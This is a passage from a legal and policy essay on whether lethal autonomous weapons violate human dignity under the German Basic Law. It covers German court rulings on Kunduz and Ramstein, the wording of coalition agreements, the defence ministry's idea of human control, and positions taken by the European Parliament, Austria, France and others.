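The second step puts Heyns's argument about judgement in constitutional terms. The broader reading of the airliner judgment gives it some support, because the state may be disposing of helpless people's lives when it leaves their deaths to a sensor. The court also said that whether the state has treated someone as an object depends on the individual case and the specific situation. This helps the argument less than it seems to, because it is an instruction to judges who review the state's conduct afterwards and doesn't require a soldier to consider each person before firing.

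Dahlmann and Dickow, researchers at the Berlin institute SWP, accept the premise but do not argue from German case law. Dederer, a constitutional lawyer, attributes the premise mainly to Heyns and Asaro and rejects it. He notes that if it were correct, Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, could never use such weapons against people.

Dederer's constitutional argument starts from other articles of the Basic Law. Article 87a provides for armed forces to defend the country, and Article 24(2) lets Germany join systems of collective security, which can involve fighting abroad. The Basic Law thus accepts war within the limits of humanitarian law, and Dederer concludes that judges have to read Article 1(1) accordingly. In his view, the constitution cannot demand a moral assessment of each combatant when humanitarian law does not require one.

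Dederer's argument is convincing about the sleeping conscript, because a constitution that provides for an army can't treat every attack on a soldier as a violation of his dignity. It establishes that killing combatants is compatible with dignity in general, but leaves some room for the claim that one way of killing them is not. The Basic Law also accepts prisons, and dignity still limits what guards may do there. Dederer can reply that humanitarian law already contains the limits that humanity requires in war. Article 1(1) would then add nothing to the treaties Germany has signed, which would be odd because dignity is the highest value in the German legal order.

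Dederer takes another constitutional objection more seriously. In war, he notes, an army exercises the executive power of the state, and German law binds that power. Two Israeli lawyers, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, argue that officials with discretion have a duty to use it, and that deploying a programmed weapon would breach this duty because its designers settled every decision in advance. Dederer answers that better technology may solve the problem. He also suggests that the program might count as a kind of administrative guideline, which ministries issue to steer how officials use their discretion.

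The comparison is ingenious, but a guideline normally goes to an official who can notice an unusual case and depart from it. No such official is involved when an autonomous weapon fires. This objection may suit a German court better than the one from dignity, since administrative judges regularly examine whether officials have used their discretion. It is also weaker, because it does not rest on Article 1(1), whose protection is absolute.

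Robin Geiß, a German international lawyer who later headed the UN's disarmament research institute, focused on responsibility for autonomous weapons. Dederer would make states liable for damage by these weapons even when nobody can prove fault, and he cites Geiß for a similar idea, though Geiß doubted that states would agree to it. *Humanity in War* quotes Geiß's 2015 warning that new rules might once again come "one war too late". Liability would give a victim's family someone to sue. It neither needs the premise about objects nor supports it, because compensation doesn't supply the judgement that was missing before the death.

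### The rule for driverless cars

The closest thing to official German support for the premise comes from the regulation of self-driving cars. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published 20 rules for automated driving. Under one of them, when a car can no longer avoid an accident, its software must not choose between potential victims by personal features such as age, sex or physical and mental condition, or offset victims against one another. In 2021 parliament added a ban on weighing lives by personal features to the Road Traffic Act.

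A German car may not pick out people by their appearance, because everyone it might hit has the same claim to safety, whatever their age. In war, however, it matters whether someone is a combatant. A weapon that selected people by their rifles and uniforms would therefore not obviously violate the commission's principle, but one that selected men of military age would.

The commission did allow programming that reduces the number of injuries in general. Nobody knows before a journey who the victims will be, so such a program can lower the risk for every road user. An autonomous weapon would not lower the risk for enemy soldiers, but it might for civilians in a war zone if it made fewer mistakes than human soldiers.

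Another rule is more useful to Maas. The commission held that real dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the actual situation, and that engineers cannot settle them in advance in a way that is ethically beyond question. It said software should not replace a responsible driver's judgement in such cases. This comes close to saying that a decision about life and death needs a human who knows the circumstances. However, the commission was giving advice about traffic, and no court has to apply it to war.

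### German forces abroad

German soldiers would most likely use such weapons outside Germany. Article 1(3) binds all German state authority to the basic rights, but it was long uncertain whether foreigners abroad could rely on them. In May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the foreign intelligence service's monitoring of foreigners' communications in other countries. According to the headnotes, *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 19. Mai 2020*, the state's duty to respect basic rights does not end at the border, although the protection may differ at home and abroad.

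Six months later, the court considered an air strike. In September 2009, Taliban fighters had seized two fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan. An informant repeatedly assured the German colonel in charge that only insurgents were near the tankers, and the colonel ordered two American aircraft to bomb them. The bombs killed or injured many people, including civilians. Relatives of the dead sued Germany for compensation and lost in every court.

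The Federal Constitutional Court also rejected their complaint in its *Order of 18 November 2020*, but it doubted part of the earlier ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court. That ruling had held that the German rules on state liability do not apply at all to foreigners harmed in armed operations abroad. The constitutional judges pointed out that basic rights also apply abroad and can give rise to claims for compensation. Brade (2020), in *Fingerzeig an die Karlsruher Kollegen*, thinks the order strengthens the protection of basic rights without finally settling liability.

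The relatives lost because the court accepted that the colonel had done nothing unlawful. He had used every source of information available to him and had no reason to expect civilians, so his forecast was valid when he made it. The court added that not every killing of a civilian in war is unlawful.

If German judges applied the same approach to an autonomous weapon, they would presumably ask what the officer who launched it could have known. For a drone that searches a valley for two days, the court would also have to decide whether a rough forecast is enough, and its ruling might limit how long and how widely German weapons could search. Such a limit would rest on the right to life and the duty of care, so the court would not need to find that killing by machine violates human dignity.

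### Weapons of Germany's allies

The constitution does not bind American forces, but Germany may have to act if they operate from its territory. In August 2012 an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamer killed a cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. The control signals between the United States and the drones passed through a relay station at the American air base in Ramstein, in south-western Germany, because the curvature of the earth meant a single satellite could not carry them. The US Air Force told the German defence ministry about the station before building it, and the ministry did not object.

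Relatives of the dead sued Germany in 2014. They won in part on appeal in 2019, when a court in Münster ordered the government to make sure the use of Ramstein complied with international law. The Federal Administrative Court reversed this in 2020. According to *No responsibility, no consequences*, published by ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the family, the judges thought the government had already taken sufficient diplomatic steps.

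The constitutional court gave its judgment on 15 July 2025. It held that Germany has a general mandate to uphold basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, even where events take place abroad. Individuals can't sue on the basis of this general mandate. It becomes a concrete duty to protect them only under two conditions, for which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025) gives the English wording:

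- There must be a "sufficient connection" between the danger and German state authority. As Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, explain, this takes a specific German contribution of some weight.
- There must be "a serious danger of systematic violation" of the international rules that protect life. Isolated breaches are not enough, although past violations can serve as evidence, as can reports by human rights organisations.

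The victims' nationality and place of residence do not matter. The judges thought the relay station seemed capable of creating the connection, because the Americans had built it specifically for such operations and Germany could influence what happened there. Frau and Brunner treat this condition as met, but osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports that the court left open whether Germany was responsible.

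The complaint failed for lack of a systematic violation. The United States counts members of an armed group as legitimate targets, whether they belong formally or by their function, even when they are not fighting at the time. The Red Cross takes a narrower view. The court did not choose between the two, but found both the American position and the German government's assessment of it legally tenable. In foreign and security policy, the government's legal view carries considerable weight as long as it is tenable. *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025) reproduces the relevant passages. Its publisher, Alpmann Schmidt, which produces law courses, comments that the ruling was of no real help to the family.

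If an ally directed autonomous drones through Ramstein, the connection to Germany might well be close enough for a duty to protect, though a drone that needs no operator may also need less help from a relay station. But that duty concerns violations of international law. If the drones regularly killed civilians because they could not distinguish civilians from fighters, Germany might have to act. If their use complied with humanitarian law and the only complaint was that no human had chosen the victims, the victims' families would have no obvious claim under the Ramstein judgment. Germany could therefore be constitutionally barred from using a weapon itself and still have no duty to stop an ally from using it with German help.

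In February 2026 the court declined to hear a complaint about arms exports to Israel, and Frau and Brunner report that it relied heavily on the principles from its Ramstein judgment. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* criticises the order as a missed chance to test whether Germany had a duty to protect and had failed to fulfil it. A complaint about exports of autonomous weapons would probably face the same obstacles.

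No court appears to have ruled on whether an autonomous weapon violates human dignity. The frequent flyers in the 2006 case could challenge a statute before anyone had died, because it expressly allowed the state to shoot down planes they might be on. No German statute expressly authorises machines to select and kill people, and the soldiers most at risk from such machines would be foreigners fighting against Germany. A case would more likely come from the relatives of someone a machine had already killed. The families from Kunduz waited 11 years for the constitutional court's answer, and the family from Khashamer waited almost 13.

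## How has the objection shaped German policy?

No German court has ruled on whether autonomous weapons violate human dignity, so politicians have had to decide what the objection requires. Since 2013 three governing coalitions have promised to oppose the most extreme autonomous weapons, and the government still says it wants them banned. It has also bought drones that carry warheads, and its defence ministry accepts that some weapons may fire without further human involvement. Whether these positions are consistent depends largely on a few words in the coalition agreements.

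### What the coalitions promised

Parties that want to govern Germany together first negotiate a written programme, called a coalition agreement. It is not law, but politicians regularly appeal to it. The table compares translated passages on autonomous weapons from these agreements.

| Year | Parties | Weapons concerned | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Christian Democrats, Social Democrats | "Fully automated" weapons that take the decision to use force away from people | Work to outlaw them under international law |
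| 2018 | Christian Democrats, Social Democrats | Autonomous weapons "removed from human control" | Reject them and seek to outlaw them worldwide |
| 2021 | Social Democrats, Greens, Free Democrats | Lethal autonomous weapons "fully removed from human control" | Reject them and actively promote outlawing them internationally |
| 2025 | Christian Democrats, Social Democrats | None in the chapter on foreign and defence policy | None |

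The 2013 wording is closest to the ethical objection because it is about who makes the decision. If a drone searches a valley for two days and attacks any soldier it finds, nobody has decided to attack those particular soldiers, so the 2013 promise would probably cover such a drone.

In 2018 the parties changed their wording to refer to the weapon as a whole instead of the decision. Their word for control, *Verfügung*, means having something at one's disposal. An officer who chooses the valley, the day and the target profile arguably has the drone at her disposal, even though it finds its own victims. The word "fully", added in 2021, makes this reading even easier, because a weapon that somebody launched for a purpose, or could call back, is not fully outside human control.

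Almost no real weapon fits the 2021 description, because armies want weapons that carry out their commanders' intentions. A weapon that nobody could command would endanger its owner as much as the enemy. Germany could therefore keep its promise without giving up any weapon it was likely to buy. Maas had complained both that machines decide over life and death and that nobody controls them. The later agreements addressed only the second complaint, although a weapon can be under control in this loose sense and still decide whom to kill.

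There are respectable reasons for a narrow ban. Germany relies on highly automated air defence systems such as the Patriot, which a carelessly defined ban would outlaw. But the Red Cross proposes banning both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and its proposal would still leave room for missile defence. A modest demand might also stand a better chance with reluctant governments, but it hasn't won them over so far. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, reports that the United States and Russia reject any rule that goes beyond existing international law.

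The promise is also ambiguous. The German verb in these agreements, *ächten*, can mean to outlaw something or merely to ostracise it. The parties to the 2013 agreement spoke of doing this under international law, which suggests a treaty. Later agreements omit that phrase, so a minister could claim to have kept their promises by joining other states in condemning the weapons.

### A ban or a declaration?

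In September 2018 Maas asked the United Nations General Assembly to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, his diplomats in Geneva were working for a political declaration that would not be legally binding. The declaration, which Germany and France had proposed in 2017, would have states affirm that human beings should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force.

Campaigners noticed the difference. A week after Maas's speech on dignity and the constitution in March 2019, activists from more than 100 organisations came to Berlin to press him for a treaty and rallied at the Brandenburg Gate with a life-sized talking robot. In *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'*, Shalal quotes the American activist Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines: "You cannot lead from the rear." The roboticist Noel Sharkey,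 a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, predicted that the rest of Europe would soon follow if Germany backed a ban.

Maas preferred a declaration because the United States, Russia and China opposed a ban, and any one of them could block a treaty in Geneva. A declaration can still establish that something is wrong before states are ready to accept legal duties. For example, the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against torture in 1975, and a treaty followed nine years later.

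Williams knew a different precedent, the ban on landmines. In 1996 the Geneva talks produced only weak restrictions on the mines, so a group of willing states left the forum and negotiated a full ban within about a year. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty still changed what most armies do. Germany could have tried the same with autonomous weapons, but the countries most likely to build them would not have joined the treaty.

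The torture precedent applies only if the states behind a declaration keep pushing for a treaty. Later in 2019 the Geneva talks produced non-binding guiding principles, and seven years later there is still no treaty. So far, the campaigners' impatience looks justified, though nobody can know whether a German campaign for a ban would have achieved more.

### What parliament's advisers found

The Bundestag heard experts on autonomous weapons in 2019, and in October 2020 it published a long report by its technology assessment office, Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl's *Autonome Waffensysteme*. Grünwald and Kehl write that armies want such weapons because they need no radio link to a base and react faster, without waiting for a signal to travel or a person to decide. For these reasons, they found, every technologically advanced country was trying to make its weapons more autonomous.

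Grünwald and Kehl also noted that, in the long dispute over definitions, governments tend to propose ones that suit their own interests because they assume that whatever a definition covers may later be banned. Grünwald and Kehl don't single out Germany, but its coalition agreements are a good example. By their report's strict definition, autonomous weapons did not yet exist in 2020, although many armed forces had weapons that the report described as precursors.

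In their chapter on ethics, Grünwald and Kehl devote a separate section to dignity, where they first examine the concept and then consider whether using autonomous weapons violates it. They treat this question separately from whether machines might fight more ethically than soldiers, and from who is responsible when something goes wrong. The separation matters because parliamentary debates easily conflate these issues, and people can mistake a reassuring answer to one for an answer to all three.

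Their most useful point for German policy concerns the phrase "human in the loop". People often assume that it is enough if a human being triggers the weapon. Grünwald and Kehl consider this far too crude to establish who acted, and who is responsible, when people work with increasingly intelligent machines. Many campaigners and some states prefer to demand meaningful human control, which the report breaks down into three conditions:

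- The person planning the attack has adequate information about its aim, effects and context.
- A human being starts the attack by a deliberate action.
- The people who plan and carry it out can be held to account for the consequences.

The report reviews several ways to regulate the weapons, from confidence-building measures and export controls to binding limits or a ban. It gives the government two main options: pursue every possibility within the Geneva talks, or extend German efforts beyond them. The second would have addressed the campaigners' main complaint, because no single opponent has a veto outside Geneva.

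### Who wanted more, and who wanted less

The churches voiced some of the plainest moral opposition. In November 2019 the synod of the Protestant Church in Germany called for autonomous weapons to be outlawed.

Industry assumed that the technology was coming. France, Germany and Spain had agreed to develop the Future Combat Air System, in which a crewed fighter would fly with a group of drones. In 2019 the aircraft maker Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up an expert forum on the responsible use of new technology in the project. Its members discussed how to design the system so that people remained responsible for attacks. That question is worthwhile, but it comes after the one Maas had raised, and a company that hopes to build the aircraft has a commercial reason to prefer it.

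Markus Grübel, a Christian Democratic member of parliament, and Sonja Müller take a similar approach in *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*. They begin with *Innere Führung*, the Bundeswehr's doctrine that soldiers are citizens in uniform, which rests on the values of the Basic Law, above all respect for human dignity. They conclude that the armed forces can't shut themselves off from artificial intelligence and must find a way to reconcile it with these values. They treat dignity as a limit on how the Bundeswehr may use the technology rather than a test of whether it should have it.

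The doctrine could support a stronger conclusion. Under the German Soldiers Act, a soldier may disobey an order that violates human dignity. The drafters of the law wanted the person who pulls the trigger to be the last safeguard against a criminal command, and an autonomous weapon removes that person. Defenders of the weapons can reply that the officer who launches the drone may still refuse, but a single officer might launch hundreds of drones, so an army that relied on them would have far fewer people who could refuse.

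The Left and the Greens have called for a ban, though the Greens then joined the government in 2021 and accepted the narrowest of the three promises. The far-right AfD complained in early 2026 about a German "dogma" of significant human control. Its members argued that Germany demands human control for ethical reasons but also the speed of algorithms, and that it can't have both. The difficulty is real, since a person who has to approve every shot will slow a weapon down, but it doesn't show that speed should take priority.

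According to a paper published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, it is undisputed in Germany that the country should use the opportunities of autonomous weapons while keeping human control. The paper advises handing decisions about life and death to machines as little as possible, which allows exceptions that a believer in inviolable dignity could not accept. It also criticises the lack of a clear official position for making it harder to talk to worried citizens, work with allies and set common standards.

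"Undisputed" is too strong a word. In *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, an essay for a peace policy circle of Social Democrats, Fersen (2026) demands that humans alone control the whole chain of military force. Taken literally, this would forbid a warship's gun from shooting down a missile on its own. Rohrbach, by contrast, accepts that autonomous missile defence can protect civilians. She objects mainly to weapons that choose people as targets or that their users can't sufficiently understand, predict or control.

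### After the invasion of Ukraine

In December 2020 the Social Democrats still refused to arm the Bundeswehr's remotely piloted drones, although a person would have chosen every target and fired every missile. Less than a year later they agreed with their new coalition partners to allow it. The same agreement contained the promise about weapons "fully removed from human control", which plainly did not cover drones with a pilot.

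German attitudes had therefore begun to change before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but the war sped up the change. The Bundestag approved missiles for the drones that April. In 2025 the Bundeswehr bought loitering munitions for trials, and in February 2026 the Bundestag conditionally approved the purchase of drones with warheads, according to *Kamikaze drones for the German Armed Forces* (2026).

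In their coalition agreement (SPD, *Koalitionsvertrag*, 2025), the current governing parties said Germany's security was more threatened than at any time since the end of the Cold War, above all by Russia. They promised to promote artificial intelligence and unmanned systems for the Bundeswehr, "including combat-capable" ones. They kept arms control as a long-term goal, but in their chapter on foreign and defence policy they mentioned neither autonomous weapons nor a ban.

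Two less prominent promises may also matter. The parties wanted to accept partner countries' certifications of equipment wherever possible, without repeating the checks, so German soldiers could receive a weapon that had been tested only to an ally's standards. The parties also recommended raising the value above which the government must submit a purchase to parliament. Members of parliament would then see fewer contracts for cheap drones and have fewer chances to attach conditions to them.

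The omission from the agreement did not mean that the government had dropped the ban. When the AfD asked how Germany could demand prohibitions in Geneva while helping NATO to write technical standards for autonomous weapons, the government answered by dividing weapons into three classes. In the Bundesregierung's *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the written reply of 1 April, these are:

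1. weapons with automated functions,
2. weapons with autonomous functions under human control,
3. fully autonomous weapons beyond human control.

The government rejects the third class and seeks an international ban on it. It wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions under human control. This answer to the AfD's question is coherent if someone can tell which class a given weapon belongs to. If the drone that searches a valley for two days has its radio off and nobody can recall it, an opponent of autonomous weapons would call it fully autonomous, but the ministry could still argue that it is under human control because an officer sent it there.

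Most of the other answers are less informative. When asked who would be responsible if a software error led a weapon to attack civilians, the government said lawyers could assess this only case by case. It said it saw no danger that insisting on human control would weaken the defence against drone swarms, because the Bundeswehr always follows the law. It called AI-supported weapons necessary for the future of the armed forces and said it also considers the risks of *not* using the technology in its risk management.

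The government never mentions human dignity in the reply. Weighing the risks of using a weapon against the risks of doing without it is normal in military planning, but the Basic Law forbids it once dignity is at stake. The government must therefore believe that weapons with autonomous functions don't violate dignity as long as people control them. It has not explained why, and its position depends on what it means by control.

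### Control without interaction

The defence ministry (BMVg) set out its view in a new policy paper on artificial intelligence. According to its table of contents, the paper devotes about a page to human control, in a chapter on responsible use that also covers risk management, documentation and testing. Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, quotes the key sentence: "Human control is not to be equated with human interaction." The trade newsletter Security.Table, in *BMVg AI Guidelines*, announced the paper as a move away from "human-in-the-loop".

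Eckert asked the ministry what this meant in practice. A spokeswoman replied that the decision to use military force remains with humans, but that how far a weapon's partly autonomous functions may be used depends on the individual case. Once a person has released the system, she said, a ship's defences could, for example, fight off approaching missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves. To rescue soldiers who had been cut off, a weapon could also lay down suppressive fire on enemy positions without further human interaction. She did not specify which steps of an attack a person must always carry out.

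The ship example differs from missile defence in that attack boats may have crews. Suppressive fire is aimed at people, to kill them or force them to take cover. In both examples, a German weapon could kill people whom nobody had individually selected.

This does not make either example a violation of dignity. If the most defensible version of the objection is right, that depends on whether someone who knew the situation judged that attacking these people was warranted. An officer who sees enemy soldiers firing from a ridge at her trapped comrades, and then releases a weapon against that ridge for five minutes, has made such a judgement. She has not made one if she releases the weapon in the morning against any position that might threaten anyone during the day, but the ministry's formula covers that case too.

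The ministry clearly meets only one of the three conditions in the Bundestag's report, since a person releases the weapon by a deliberate action. Whether that person has adequate information depends on how long ago they released the weapon and how wide an area it covers. On accountability, the government has so far promised only to look at each case.

Eckert sees a clear break with earlier policy. In 2020 the government told the Left party that a human being must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon, and that the decision to use lethal force must remain with people. The change is real but may be smaller than he suggests. The 2020 statement referred to the use "as such", with its limits and conditions, which could already mean the decision to deploy a weapon rather than each shot it fires. The ministry has now openly adopted that reading.

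The vocabulary has also changed, and the ministry now speaks of "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. In 2020 Grünwald and Kehl recorded that the United States rejected meaningful human control and preferred "appropriate levels" of human judgement, partly because it thought less human involvement could sometimes make weapons faster and more precise. German officials have kept the word "control", which the Americans avoided, but have borrowed the word "appropriate", which makes the term flexible.

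Most citizens have probably seen a simpler account. On its website, the Bundeswehr (2026) says that people should keep making the important decisions, with support from artificial intelligence. Few readers would guess from this that a machine might be allowed to fire on an enemy position by itself.

### Germany's position in November 2026

Germany took its broader idea of control to Geneva. Eckert reports that its delegates argued that a human being need not have permanent, direct control of a weapon. The argument is reasonable up to a point, because a gunner has no control over a shell in flight. But Germany made it while other governments were already weakening the text under negotiation. By September, Rohrbach writes, negotiators had removed a reference to ethical standards, an explicit reference to human rights and a requirement that a person check targets generated by artificial intelligence.

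Only a list of elements for an "instrument" remained, and it did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of voluntary standards. More than 70 states wanted binding rules, and the Peruvian chair proposed drafting a new protocol to the weapons convention by 2028. On 6 November, Bundestag researchers thought a binding protocol rather unlikely, given American and Russian resistance. The lawyer Christian Marxsen still urged Germany to press hard for international regulation. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, Marxsen (2026) points out that the Bundeswehr intends to use weapons with autonomous capabilities, while human control still needs a more precise definition.

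Germany backed negotiations at the November conference without settling in advance whether the result should be binding. This aligned it with the states that wanted progress and avoided an open dispute with Washington. Its position was close to that of Maas's diplomats in 2019, but by the time of the conference many more states were ready for a treaty. The delegates agreed that there should be limits of some kind but left open when and how to set them, according to Abendzeitung's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026).

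American and Russian opposition explains why Germany has no treaty to sign, but not why it has no law of its own. If these weapons violate the core principles of the German constitution, the Bundestag could forbid the Bundeswehr to use them without waiting for an international agreement. It has passed no such law under any government since 2013, even for the very narrow class of weapons that all of those governments say they reject.

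## How have other Europeans framed the objection?

Elsewhere in Europe, opponents of autonomous weapons less often rely on dignity alone. They also argue from accountability, the right to life or humanitarian law, and their choice of argument affects which weapons they want to ban. Someone who fears that nobody will answer for a killing can accept an autonomous weapon once an officer is clearly responsible for it, but this does not satisfy someone who believes that only a person may judge whether another person should die.

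### Four votes in the European Parliament

The European Parliament called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" in February 2014, in a resolution that was mainly about piloted drones. *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (Salafranca Sánchez-Neyra, Danjean and colleagues, 2014) listed the ban alongside demands that governments investigate civilian deaths and stop unlawful targeted killings. The motion relied on human rights and humanitarian law and never mentioned dignity. It gave no separate reason for the ban, which left a gap in its case because human pilots had flown the drones it criticised. Members passed the resolution by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions (European Parliament, *Resolution on the use of armed drones*, 2014).

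In September 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. The *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018) records members' worries about badly written code and cyberattacks, and Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* also mentions an arms race. But the first point in Parliament's press release, reproduced in Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018), was that humans should always be accountable for life-or-death decisions. Members demanded a common EU position before that November's talks in Geneva and, as *European Parliament's New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI* recounts, an international ban on weapons that strike without meaningful human control.

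Christof Heyns's research was one of the main sources for the 2018 resolution, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018). But accountability is a weaker requirement than the human judgement Heyns asked for, because an officer can accept responsibility in advance for every death a drone will cause over two days without considering any of them.

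Members defined the weapons broadly, from missiles that can select targets to learning machines that decide "whom, when and where to fight". They said that EU forces operated no such weapons, although European warships already carried guns that select and shoot down missiles by themselves. That claim is consistent with their definition only if an operator's power to stop the gun counts as meaningful control.

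The centre-right European People's Party, then the largest group, had first proposed a much milder text. Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018), in *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, also argued from accountability but did not ask for a ban. They counted a weapon as autonomous only if its designers had built it to change its own logic, disregard its original task and rewrite its rules of engagement. They considered control meaningful if the operator could change the weapon's task or break off an attack. Like the German coalition's 2021 promise, this text would have left governments free to buy almost anything. The group later joined five others in tabling the resolution that called for a ban.

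In a third resolution, in January 2021, members of the European Parliament insisted on respect for human dignity and human rights in all EU defence activities, according to a press release on Wired-Gov. The decision to select a target and kill "must always be made by a human exercising meaningful control and judgement", according to a passage quoted in Janes' *New European Parliament report calls for hemming in use of military AI*. This comes close to Heyns's argument, because it requires someone to judge as well as to answer for the result.

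The demands that followed were muddled. Members wanted to ban killer robots, but they also said that lethal autonomous weapons should be a "last resort" and lawful only under strict human control, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*. A weapon that is banned outright cannot also be allowed as a last resort, so members were presumably using one name for two kinds of weapon, those that people control and those that nobody does. The committee that drafted the text gave the reason for control more plainly. According to the European Parliament summary of its report, the committee said that humans must decide between life and death.

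The 2021 resolution passed by only 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. It also dealt with facial recognition, courts and health care, so the vote doesn't show that the objection had lost support.

By January 2026 members of the European Parliament were mainly concerned with defending Europe against Russia. In *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), they recalled Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases with drones launched from lorries. They noted that its technology let drones "autonomously identify and engage military targets", and they encouraged the EU's defence fund to keep supporting research into autonomous drones. They also warned that fully autonomous drones could bring swarm attacks and targeted assassinations, and they called on governments to observe humanitarian law and "a human-in-the-loop principle".

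Taken strictly, that principle rules out a drone that engages targets autonomously. The passages are consistent if autonomy is acceptable against parked bombers but not people, though the members did not draw that distinction there. The European Parliament adopted the text by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions.

None of these resolutions is binding. Dahlmann and Dickow say this about the 2018 resolution, and the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) describes the latest one as non-legislative. Member states decide how their armies fight, but Parliament has helped write the conditions for EU defence funding, which exclude some autonomous weapons.

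Federica Mogherini, the EU's foreign policy chief in 2018, agreed with Parliament that humans must make decisions on lethal force and remain accountable for them. But EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* describes the Geneva convention as the right place to regulate the weapons, although the convention works by consensus. The European Left's *AI* (2026) shows that the party was still campaigning for a ban in October 2026.

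### Advisers and human rights lawyers

In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, made a much more general argument from dignity. It held that only human beings are autonomous in the moral sense, so nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine. The group also argued that dignity requires people to be able to intervene meaningfully in matters that concern them, and that it is therefore wrong to manage people like objects or data, even where the technology would allow it.

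This principle fits Maas's complaint about anonymous datasets very well, but it is as broad as the campaigners' idea of digital dehumanisation. The group observed that the software in autonomous weapons is not very different from civilian software. On weapons, it asked only that the debate turn to what meaningful human control should consist of and how to establish it. A principle that applies to every automated decision about people gives no special reason to ban lethal ones, unless one adds that death is irreversible or that killing needs a stricter justification than, for example, refusing a loan.

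The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states, is responsible for the European Convention on Human Rights. Members of its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) proposed in July 2019 that it examine autonomous weapons. In January 2023 the assembly adopted a resolution based on a report by the Swiss politician Damien Cottier. The assembly argued from humanitarian law and from the right to life in Article 2 of the convention, and concluded that states can guarantee respect for these rules only by keeping weapons under human control. It favoured banning weapons that operate wholly outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons.

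Article 2 requires more than a lawful target. Outside war, officials may use lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, and the European Court of Human Rights also examines how they planned the operation. In 1995 it ruled against Britain over the shooting of three IRA members in Gibraltar. The soldiers honestly believed that the suspects were about to detonate a bomb, so the judges did not blame them for firing. But the court faulted the authorities for giving the soldiers mistaken assumptions as if they were facts and for not arresting the suspects earlier. A court could likewise ask what an autonomous weapon's commanders knew, what they set it to attack and whether they had left themselves a way to avoid killing.

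This argument is strongest against police robots. It is weaker in war, because the convention lets states set aside the right to life for deaths that result from lawful acts of war. The convention also protects people from unnecessary killing rather than from killing by machine, so a necessary attack that a commander planned carefully might satisfy it.

### Austria, France, Britain and the Netherlands

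| Country | Main argument | What it would ban | What it would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Humanity: machines must not decide who lives and dies | Autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Other autonomous weapons, under binding rules |
| France | Military command and humanitarian law | Fully autonomous weapons outside the chain of command | Weapons with some autonomy, under a commander |
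| United Kingdom | Existing humanitarian law | Only weapons that cannot comply with that law | Weapons with human involvement suited to the context |
| Netherlands | Humanitarian law and responsibility | Fully autonomous weapons | Weapons whose targets and use people have defined beforehand |

Austria has pressed hardest for a treaty. It joined Brazil and Chile in proposing negotiations in 2018, and by 2020 it was one of 30 states that wanted a preventive ban, according to *Licence to Kill* (Reitmeier, 2020), a study for Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation. In April 2024 Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, held a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads" and compared the situation to that of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bomb.

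As in Maas's speech, "humanity" can mean humankind or humane conduct, and Schallenberg drew on both. The double meaning helps a diplomat who needs many allies, since a government can fear an uncontrolled arms race without having any view on dignity. Austria also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. But the assembly cannot impose a treaty. The Geneva conference, which *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) dates to 16–20 November 2026, ended without the negotiating mandate Austria had sought for eight years.

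France strongly rejects killer robots, but its rejection covers very few weapons. In 2019 its defence minister, Florence Parly, promised that the Terminator would not march in the Bastille Day parade. Two years later, her ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons from lethal weapons that include some autonomy. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, especially those about whom to attack, and can act without any commander assessing the situation. The committee rejected such weapons because they would break the chain of command, could not guarantee respect for humanitarian law and would conflict with the ethics of soldiers.

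These reasons are mostly about commanders and soldiers, with little about the person who dies. Like the later German coalition agreements, they leave room for weapons that find their own victims within limits a commander has set. In Geneva in 2022, France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other European countries proposed outlawing the first category and regulating the second. The three classes of weapon in the German government's reply of April 2026 are based on much the same distinction.

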